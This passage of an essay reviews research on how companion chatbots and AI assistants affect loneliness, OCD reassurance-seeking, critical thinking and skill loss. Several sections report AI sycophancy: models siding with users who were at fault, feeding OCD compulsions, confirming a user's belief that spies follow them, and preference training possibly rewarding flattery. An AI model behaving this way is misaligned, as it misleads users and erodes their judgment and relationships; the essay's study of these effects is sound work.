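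Direct evidence on how companion chatbots affect resilience is missing. PsyPost describes a study which found that talking to Replika, a companion app, can ease loneliness, but this doesn't show how users would cope with stress if they lost it. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a random half of a group a companion for several months, withdrawing it, and then comparing how both halves handled a stressful event.

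### When people seem like harder work

An agreeable chatbot could also affect relationships by making other people seem difficult. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. People with the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough.

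In a three-week study with 1,364 people, those using an affirming chatbot ended up a little less satisfied with their social lives than those using a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them. The researchers think people became less satisfied because the chatbot now seemed nearly as understanding as their friends. These results concern how people judge their relationships. Finding out whether they also become worse at arguing, listening or apologising would require observing them with other people.

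Human company, even a stranger's, may help in ways that a supportive chatbot can't. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with students who had just started college. Texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness over time, but chatting with a highly supportive AI did not. A stranger can become a friend, and also needs something from the conversation.

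In *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein (2024) are less concerned about people who talk to machines than about people who let machines talk for them. They argue that effort in a relationship shows the other person that we care and can make us care more, as when a husband comes to love his wife more deeply by nursing her through a long illness. Remembering a birthday meant more before Facebook sent reminders. Someone who struggles to write to a grieving friend has to imagine what the friend is going through, and having a chatbot write the message removes that need.

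Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no experiment. It is persuasive for messages whose point is the effort, such as condolences, but not for messages that merely arrange a meeting. It also assumes that people would make the effort without help. Someone who dreads saying the wrong thing to a grieving friend may not write at all, and a clumsy draft that she improves with help is better than silence.

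### Asking for reassurance again and again

The clearest case for harm concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which affects about 2.3% of Americans at some point in their lives. People with OCD have recurring, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and do things to relieve the distress (compulsions). Suppose Tom drives home and then wonders if he hit a cyclist. He felt no bump, but he can't be certain. His wife tells him he would have noticed, and he feels better for ten minutes. Then he wonders if he described the road correctly, so he asks her again.

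Asking for reassurance is Tom's compulsion, and the relief it brings keeps the fear going, as with Sam at bedtime. In the standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, people face the thought and resist the compulsion. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, has clients put off asking, for five minutes at first and then for longer. They also practise answering the doubt with "maybe that will happen, maybe not".

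Tom's wife will eventually get tired or refuse to answer. *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* (Friars and Flynn, 2025), a letter by two psychiatrists in Dublin, points out that a chatbot has no such limit. It also adapts its answer to each new version of the question, which a web page can't do. The psychiatrists suspect that bouts of reassurance-seeking that would once have ended on their own can now continue.

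Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, examined 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, in which people asked a chatbot for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make their decisions. Some had switched to a chatbot to spare their families. One poster thought friends had noticed an improvement, but the poster was now asking ChatGPT the questions instead. Switching to a chatbot could hide a worsening illness from the people best placed to notice it.

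Therapists have similar stories. Newsday reports that a client on Long Island said she had the worst week of her life after she began sharing her intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, which supported her overthinking. In QOSHE's *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), another psychologist worries about clients who use ChatGPT compulsively.

These are accounts of people who were already struggling, so they can't show how common the problem is or how much of it the chatbot caused. But clinicians have long known that repeated reassurance keeps OCD going, and reassurance from a chatbot probably does the same. This is no reason for a person without OCD to worry about asking once about a rash.

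A chatbot could also help Tom by offering support instead of reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed 20 patients and distinguished seeking reassurance from seeking support. Tom seeks reassurance when he wants someone to remove his doubt, and support when he wants help getting through the evening despite it. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, says AI can suggest exposure exercises and remind people not to seek reassurance, but warns that it tends to reassure them anyway. Chatbots are also inconsistent. One of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them, and another reported that it had encouraged their compulsions.

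### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote *Against frictionless AI*, argues in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem* (2025) that loneliness is useful because it hurts. Like hunger or physical pain, it pushes people to do something about its cause. A lonely man may phone an old friend, apologise to his sister or notice that he bores people. If a chatbot takes the pain away, he has less reason to phone or apologise, and he won't learn that he bores people from a chatbot that treats everything he says as fascinating.

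This argument holds only if chatbots relieve loneliness well enough that people stop looking for company. In the trials by Kirk, by Guingrich and Graziano and by Li, weeks of conversation didn't reduce loneliness, so people should still have felt the loneliness that prompts them to seek company, although the Replika study did find some relief. Brief relief could still matter if it comes just when a person would otherwise have phoned someone. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the people who gave up AI saw more of others while becoming less lonely, so growing loneliness probably didn't drive them to it, and some of them sought people out because they needed to ask a question.

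Bloom makes an exception for people who can't do anything about their loneliness. In the New Yorker essay, he writes that for some elderly or cognitively impaired people, loneliness is "a signal that can't be acted on" and only causes suffering. The same could be true of someone whose disability keeps her at home, or of a man in the first months after his wife's death. For them, the alternative to an evening with a chatbot may be an evening alone, and comfort is worth having even if it teaches them nothing. Some may also find that their mental health improves. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a conversational program reduced symptoms of both.

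A chatbot can also help a lonely person get back in touch with people. If a man hasn't spoken to his brother since a funeral, it could help him decide how to begin the call and let him practise. But he might also enjoy the chatbot's company so much that he never calls. Researchers haven't yet compared these two effects, and which one is stronger may depend on whether his brother would take the call.

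People with nobody else to talk to also have the most to lose if a company changes its product. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by an isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that it wasn't human. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that found similar losses among Replika users. Dependence may be worth accepting for someone who would otherwise have no one to talk to, but a developer can take that comfort away overnight, before the user has had a chance to find anyone else.

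## Whether people keep judging for themselves

People also ask chatbots whether a symptom is serious, whether to leave a job and who was in the wrong in a quarrel. These questions call for judgment, which means weighing reasons, noticing errors and reaching one's own decision. Someone who accepts the chatbot's answer without thinking hasn't used her judgment, though she may still be able to.

Suppose Grace, an accountant, approves an assistant's tax summary that contains a mistake, and the faulty summary goes to her client. If she didn't read it but could have found the mistake in five minutes, she only withheld her judgment on that occasion. If she read it carefully and missed a mistake that she would have caught two years ago, her ability has declined.

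Researchers could tell these apart only by testing people without the assistant, for instance by asking them to find planted errors. The best-known studies of AI and judgment instead recorded what people did or felt during a task.

### What workers say about their own thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether activities such as analysing a problem took more or less effort with AI.

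People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, and generally said it took less effort with AI. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Many described checking the AI's work. For example, a teacher noticed that a picture she had generated for a lesson on hand washing showed no soap dispensers, so she changed her request.

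404 Media's coverage of the survey quoted a line about people being left "atrophied and unprepared". The line comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument about automation. It isn't a finding of the survey, which questioned people only once and didn't test anyone's ability.

The answers are also only a rough measure of how much people thought. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking, and the examples of it they showed participants beforehand may have prompted some to report more. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment, since a person who gathers facts faster can weigh them just as well. Workers may also trust AI most with easy tasks that it usually gets right, where checking less is sensible.

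### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, attracted even more attention. They used electroencephalography to record electrical activity through the scalps of 54 people writing essays with or without ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks for memory, attention and planning. These users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

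These results mostly show what happened while people were writing. People who let ChatGPT compose their sentences had less to do, so they would naturally find those sentences harder to remember. That doesn't mean their abilities had weakened, just as a slower pulse when riding uphill on an electric bicycle instead of an ordinary one doesn't mean the rider's heart has weakened.

Kosmyna and colleagues named the effect "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to programmers, who used "debt" for the later problems caused by releasing immature code to save time. Only the study's last session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, could reveal such a delayed effect. They still seemed less engaged than the comparison group, but only 18 people took part in that session, and only some of them had been using ChatGPT.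 The comparison group had also practised writing unaided in the earlier sessions, so part of the difference may be missed practice, as in the fraction experiments.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample, the EEG methods and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also doubt that other researchers could reproduce the analysis.

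*PAUSE* describes a study by Gerlich that came closer to measuring ability. Among its 666 participants, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This is a correlation, so the reason may be that people who already think less critically use AI more.

### Accepting wrong answers

An experimenter can test whether people are using their own judgment by secretly giving them bad advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p.

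In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

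The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether they would be more careful if accuracy mattered. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows how many puzzles people solved, including those on which they had a chatbot but didn't consult it:

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
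|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3. Online, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3. Online, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would have reached it themselves. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If it affected only the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So wrong advice changed roughly a quarter of those answers from right to wrong, which is still a lot.

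People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

With the bonus and feedback, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. But they also solved many more puzzles without the chatbot, so part of the improvement came from trying harder in general. The gap in accuracy between puzzles with right and wrong advice barely narrowed, from 37.8 points to 35.5. Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and feedback together, so they can't say which mattered more.

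In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but didn't reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be misled, while those who did better on an intelligence test or enjoyed thinking hard were less likely to be.

Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, distinguishes surrender from offloading in general because the AI's output replaces the user's judgment instead of supporting it. The distinction is useful but hard to observe. Shaw and Nave counted accepting a wrong answer as surrender, yet some people may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing.

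People in these experiments held back their own judgment but seem to have kept the ability to use it. In the second and third experiments, everyone also got one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point. With no time limit or bonus, people solved 47% of these puzzles in the second experiment and 42% in the third, about the same as the 46% solved by people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that people became worse at reasoning during the session. The experiments did not follow them after that.

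Good judgment sometimes means saying "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say this, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

A wrong belief can matter more than a wrong answer to a puzzle because it can guide what a person does for years. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "belief offloading" to mean relying on an outside source to form, maintain or revise a belief. A person might ask an assistant whether a local tax is fair, accept its answer as her own view, and later vote accordingly. People have long taken beliefs from newspapers, doctors and friends, but the paper also raises the concern that group norms could change when many people rely on AI in this way.

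### Advice that takes the user's side

People are especially likely to welcome a belief that flatters them. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by testing how common it is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current ones may behave differently.

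Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

After discussing a real conflict with the approving chatbot, people felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

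The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the result. If a man leaves a friend waiting in the rain out of spite, for example, a reply about his right to set boundaries gives him no reason to think about the friend. People trusted the same advice less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this didn't protect them from its influence.

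The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some of it by making people feel guiltier. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Also, nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, and a person who did nothing wrong may be right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad judgment, since other people had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

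People rated replies from the chatbot that took their side as 9% to 15% better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an affirming chatbot made friends and relatives seem harder to talk to.

### Decisions handed over in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for lapses of judgment outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

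They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that don't reflect her own values, or acts against those values. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

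A conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

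| Type | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that spies are following the user | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Borrowed value judgments | The user trusts only Claude on right and wrong | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions against one's values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

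Severe cases are rare, but a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day if there were 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. Some people asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next line. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

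These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate". The researchers also saw only single conversations. They would have missed anyone who regretted a message the next day and never told Claude, so they think the true rate of harm is probably higher.

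Sharma and colleagues state that their definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A person may be able to write a public comment that reflects her views and still submit one that doesn't. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone's judgment has deteriorated.

### How approval can reward bad advice

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. People choose which conversations to rate, so this may not hold for all users. But the result fits the preference for flattery in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

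This matters because developers use people's ratings to train assistants. In a common method, people compare or rate replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will like. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that take their side, the assistant can learn to take the user's side, even if nobody intended it.

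People usually rate a reply before they find out what happens when they follow it, so they can't mark it down for harm they haven't noticed yet. The man who left his friend in the rain may be pleased to read that he did nothing wrong, and lose the friend a month later. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Conversations were rated below average when they contained evidence, often an expression of regret, that a user had acted against their values or made a value judgment that wasn't their own. Conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief were rated above average, since a user who still holds the belief has no reason to complain about it.

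But training on preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the replies in general. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the test suggests that this preference model would not have fixed the problem or made it much worse.

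### When relying on an assistant is good judgment

High ratings may also mean that people want to hand over some decisions, sometimes for good reason. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Even their sabotaged chatbot did little harm overall. It was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. Many people would have been wrong without the chatbot, so its right answers helped them and its wrong answers could hurt only the rest.

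Suppose Maya runs a toy shop and has 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a product needs a safety label. She would get 70 right by herself, and her assistant gets 90 right. If they make their mistakes independently, the answers divide like this:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maya right | 63 | 7 |
| Maya wrong | 27 | 3 |

Maya and the assistant disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of those. If Maya can't investigate further, she should follow the assistant every time, which gets her 90 right answers. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets only 70. But if she can ask the safety regulator about the 34 questions, she gets 97. She has to work out her own answers first to know which 34 to ask about.

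Now suppose the rules have just changed. The assistant gets only 50 of the 100 questions right, while Maya, who has read the new rules, still gets 70. They disagree on 50 questions, and she is right on 35 of them. If she follows the assistant out of habit, her score falls from 70 to 50.

Maya may accept every answer without argument in both cases. In the first case, her deference is justified if she has good reason to think the assistant is more accurate than she is on this kind of question, perhaps because she has checked a sample of its answers. She must also be prepared to stop deferring if the evidence changes. In the second, she has no such reason, so her acceptance is uncritical even when the answer happens to be right.

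By this standard, many of Shaw and Nave's participants behaved reasonably. ChatGPT is normally good at such puzzles, and participants who got no feedback had no easy way to discover the tampering. Those who got feedback had more reason to be suspicious but still accepted 58% of the wrong answers they received. However, seven puzzles gave them little time to learn how unreliable the chatbot was.

The more accurate an assistant is, the more reason people have to defer to it. If Maya's assistant made only one mistake in 1,000 questions, she would disagree with it about 300 times and, on average, be right in fewer than one of those disagreements. Investigating every disagreement would waste her time, unless a single mistake could injure a child.

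An assistant's accuracy is a weaker reason to defer to it when Maya is deciding whether to forgive her sister. The assistant may predict her sister's response better than Maya can, and it may point out something Maya has overlooked. But the decision also depends on what matters to Maya, which she may not know until she has thought about it herself.

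## Which losses of ability matter, and who should decide

If Maya defers to an accurate assistant for ten years, she will probably forget much of what she knew about safety labels. That loss may not be worth worrying about. People have handed skills over to tools for thousands of years and have mostly been glad they did.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this objection in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that finding a ship's longitude once took enormous intellectual effort, and now a satellite receiver gives anyone their position with no expertise. Nobody mourns the old skill. People do sometimes miss what they gave up, but not enough to go back to it. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans remembers how people looking for one library book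 would find a more interesting one beside it, but he hasn't set foot in a library for decades.

### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from about 370 BC, the god Theuth offers writing to the king of Egypt as an aid to memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and will seem to know a great deal while knowing little. He was probably right that readers memorise less than reciters of long poems did. But writing also let people follow arguments too long to hold in mind, and learn from people who had died centuries earlier. Few people today would give that up to be able to recite the *Iliad*, but most have never had such a memory, so they can't really know what they are missing.

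Researchers have tested calculators much more thoroughly. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) compared two large reviews that together cover 133 studies. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons did about as well as other pupils at calculating in tests without calculators (0.14 standard deviations better in the older review and 0.02 worse in the newer one). They did clearly better than other pupils when they could also use calculators in the test (by 0.64 and 0.32 standard deviations, respectively).

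The older review, Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), found one exception. Sustained calculator use in Grade 4, at age nine or ten, appeared to damage basic skills, with an estimated loss of 0.15 standard deviations across seven studies. Ellington's *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) reviewed later research and found that calculators neither helped nor harmed the calculation skills of average pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade, but combining so many grades could hide a problem in one of them. Few of the studies tested pupils again after a delay.

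These results may be good partly because schools went on teaching arithmetic. Hodgen and colleagues describe an English project in which primary pupils had calculators throughout, while their teachers also taught mental methods and expected them to use the calculators responsibly. Those pupils later used calculators less often than a comparison group and worked more in their heads. The calculators may have contributed little to this, since the teaching changed too, but pupils can clearly keep a skill while using a tool that replaces it when someone keeps teaching the skill.

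Satellite navigation is closer to a case where nobody decides which losses of ability matter. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) pooled 18 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and found that people who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings slightly less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). The correlation with the ability to find one's way was +0.07, with a margin of error from −0.28 to +0.41, so GPS could have helped or harmed that ability. Miola and colleagues rated 69% of the studies they reviewed as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

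The most alarming evidence comes from *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020), which retested 13 drivers after three years and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing a map of a virtual maze. But the sample was tiny, and only three of the 11 measures compared with hours of GPS use showed a significant decline. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 Americans with a navigation game that predicts real-world performance, and found no significant link between performance and reliance on GPS.

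People who use GPS probably learn less about the places they pass through, and it is unclear whether they become worse navigators. Most drivers don't seem to mind, because they nearly always have a phone and getting lost rarely delays them by more than half an hour.

This history is good evidence that not every lost skill is a harm, but weaker evidence that the next loss will be harmless. A pupil with a calculator still decides which sum to do, and a driver with GPS still decides where to go. An AI assistant can also suggest which sum to do or where to go, so its user can hand over much more at once.

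### Whether a tool can be part of the ability

A more radical reply is that someone with a good enough tool hasn't lost anything. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers supplied the argument in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes their main example. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia and writes things down in a notebook, looks up the address in it and goes there too.

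Clark and Chalmers think Otto's notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains that they credit both people with the same standing belief about where the museum is, which Otto has before he opens the notebook and Inga has before she recalls the address. *Situated Psychology* quotes their general rule that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside someone's head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. The conditions a tool must meet to qualify include reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility, according to *Enacting Media*.

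If an assistant can meet these conditions, it seems unfair to test people without it. Nobody would test Otto's ability to get to a museum by first taking away his notebook. By the same reasoning, it would seem fairer to judge Ana by the 18 equations she solved with her assistant than by the 9 she solved alone.

One answer is that Ana has less secure access to her assistant than Otto has to his notebook, which he carries everywhere. She can't take the assistant into an exam, and she could lose it if her subscription lapses or the company withdraws the model.

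She also has a weaker claim than Otto to call its contents her own. Otto wrote his entries, so he had already accepted what he reads in them. An assistant produces sentences its user has never thought, and a company can change how it writes them overnight. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), which considers people who draw and write with generative AI, lists creative atrophy, alienation and unequal power among the risks.

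The more an assistant resembles Otto's notebook, the more its user also depends on it being right, because a tool seems to qualify as part of someone's mind only if she trusts it. Inga, for example, doesn't usually check her memory against a map. A person who trusts an assistant that much won't catch its mistakes, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants didn't.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. That helps explain why people take up assistants so readily. But people also readily take to things that can be bad for them, such as sugar, so it doesn't show which assistants are good for them.

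Other researchers accept that thinking depends heavily on tools but deny that the tools are literally parts of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this the embedded view. We don't need to settle the dispute to decide which losses matter, since both sides can agree that Otto will miss the exhibition if he loses his notebook. But the extended-mind view adds a useful warning that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, someone who takes it away to make him exercise his memory is injuring him.

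### Five grounds for caring about a loss

Losing an ability could matter for at least five reasons:

1. The tool may be absent when the person needs it.
2. She needs the skill to check the tool.
3. Other skills rest on it.
4. Exercising it has value in itself.
5. She would not have agreed to lose it.

Hardly any of these apply to Ruth, who is 74 and has an assistant prepare her tax return. She used to do it herself and has forgotten how. If the assistant is unavailable, she can wait a day or phone an accountant. Nothing else she does depends on knowing the tax rules, she never enjoyed them, and she would gladly have agreed to lose the knowledge. The only real concern is checking, because she might never notice if the assistant missed an allowance every year.

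But checking a tool's answer often takes less skill than doing the task yourself. Ruth can check that both her pensions appear and that the total is close to last year's. A pupil who multiplies 48 by 52 and sees 24,960 on her calculator can tell that she has made a mistake, because 50 times 50 is only 2,500. Hodgen and colleagues recommend teaching estimation for this purpose. Estimation would catch an extra digit, but not an answer of 2,486 instead of 2,496.

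The first two grounds apply much more strongly to Priya, a surgeon who operates with a guidance system. Suppose the system is down for one hour in every 1,000, and she operates for 1,000 hours a year. She will have to manage without it for about an hour a year, and a hospital with 50 such surgeons will face about 50 such hours. A patient in the middle of an operation can't wait for the system to come back, so the hospital needs surgeons who can finish unaided, or colleagues close enough to take over. Surgeons also need to recognise bad guidance before they cut. Whether Priya minds losing the skill hardly matters, because she can't consent to the risk on her patients' behalf.

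Ellie is ten and learning fractions. She will probably have a calculator within reach all her life, but she still needs to learn fractions because later mathematics depends on them. At fourteen she may meet the equation 1/x = 1/2 + 1/3. If she can add fractions, she gets 1/x = 5/6, so x = 6/5. If she can't, she has to ask for help before she has started to think about x.

People can easily exaggerate how much depends on a skill. In both of the reviews that Hodgen and colleagues compared, pupils who used calculators in lessons were slightly better at solving problems, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so pupils don't have to do every calculation by hand to think mathematically. But those pupils were still learning arithmetic, so the finding doesn't extend to a child who never learned what 1/3 means.

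Ellie also can't agree in the way that Ruth can. She doesn't yet know what algebra is or whether she will want to be an engineer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which adults hold in trust until the children can choose for themselves. That right doesn't require adults to keep every option open, since time spent on fractions can't be spent on the piano. But fractions lead to so many other subjects that an adult who let Ellie skip them would be deciding a great deal for her.

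### A writer with dyslexia

Daniel is dyslexic and writes reports for a housing charity. He has strong views about housing and can argue for them well in conversation, but spelling and sentence order take him hours. An assistant turns his dictated notes into clean text.

If Daniel loses the assistant, he is back where he was before he had it, which is bad for him but isn't deskilling. He can check its work by having a computer read the text aloud and asking himself whether he agrees. His arguments don't seem to depend on his spelling, which is some evidence for Ippolito's doubt that people must master spelling to think. The effort he puts into spelling has never done him much good. A fluent writer might spend five minutes on a paragraph that takes Daniel an hour, so a rule that everyone must write unaided would be much harder on him, even though it would appear to treat everyone alike.

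Reyburn, in *Against sloppification*, accepts AI in hearing aids but opposes letting it take over any meaningful work that the mind can do. Daniel's case shows that this line is hard to draw, because spelling is mental work, but help with it gives him access to a job, much as a hearing aid might.

It makes more sense to ask which parts of the work Daniel is handing over. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws on research into "distributed cognition", which studies how people and tools divide up a task. If Daniel decides what to recommend and the assistant fixes the sentences, he keeps practising the skill his job depends on. If he also lets it choose the recommendations, he risks losing that skill, just as someone without dyslexia would.

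A dyslexic adult may accept losing some of his ability to spell but not his ability to argue, and he can judge that better than a software company can. Requiring him to prove his disability before he gets help would burden him and exclude people who have never been diagnosed. A dyslexic seven-year-old is a harder case, because good teaching may still greatly improve her reading and spelling.

### Value in the doing

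The claim that exercising a skill has value in itself is harder to test than the other grounds. In her 2015 book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement takes a difficult process and a result that the person competently brings about. Someone who finds a proof by luck hasn't achieved it, and neither has someone who gets it from an AI assistant by typing one line. On her view, much of an achievement's value comes from exercising the will and reason that the difficulty demands.

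This account explains why a hiker may value a summit more than a chairlift passenger does. But it also seems to give Ruth a reason to do her own taxes, because that would be harder. If she has such a reason, it is a weak one, and she could put the same effort into something she cares about, such as her garden.

Psychologists have found that people often value what they have worked for. In a 2012 study by Michael Norton and colleagues, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents on average to keep it, while others offered 48 cents for an identical ready-built box. This falls far short of showing that effort makes a life meaningful. The evidence about AI is mixed: many of the chess players found training less rewarding when they could reveal the best move, but the Middlebury students enjoyed their task more with ChatGPT. This may be because the students disliked the work they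 gave to ChatGPT, while the chess players wanted to find the moves themselves.

In September 2026, after AI systems had solved several major problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on what mathematicians' work is for. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (full text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). A famous problem was useful partly because anyone who solved it had to find new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. If a machine supplies a solution nobody understands, mathematicians get the answer without the understanding they wanted from it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces this position to an earlier medallist, William Thurston, who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems.

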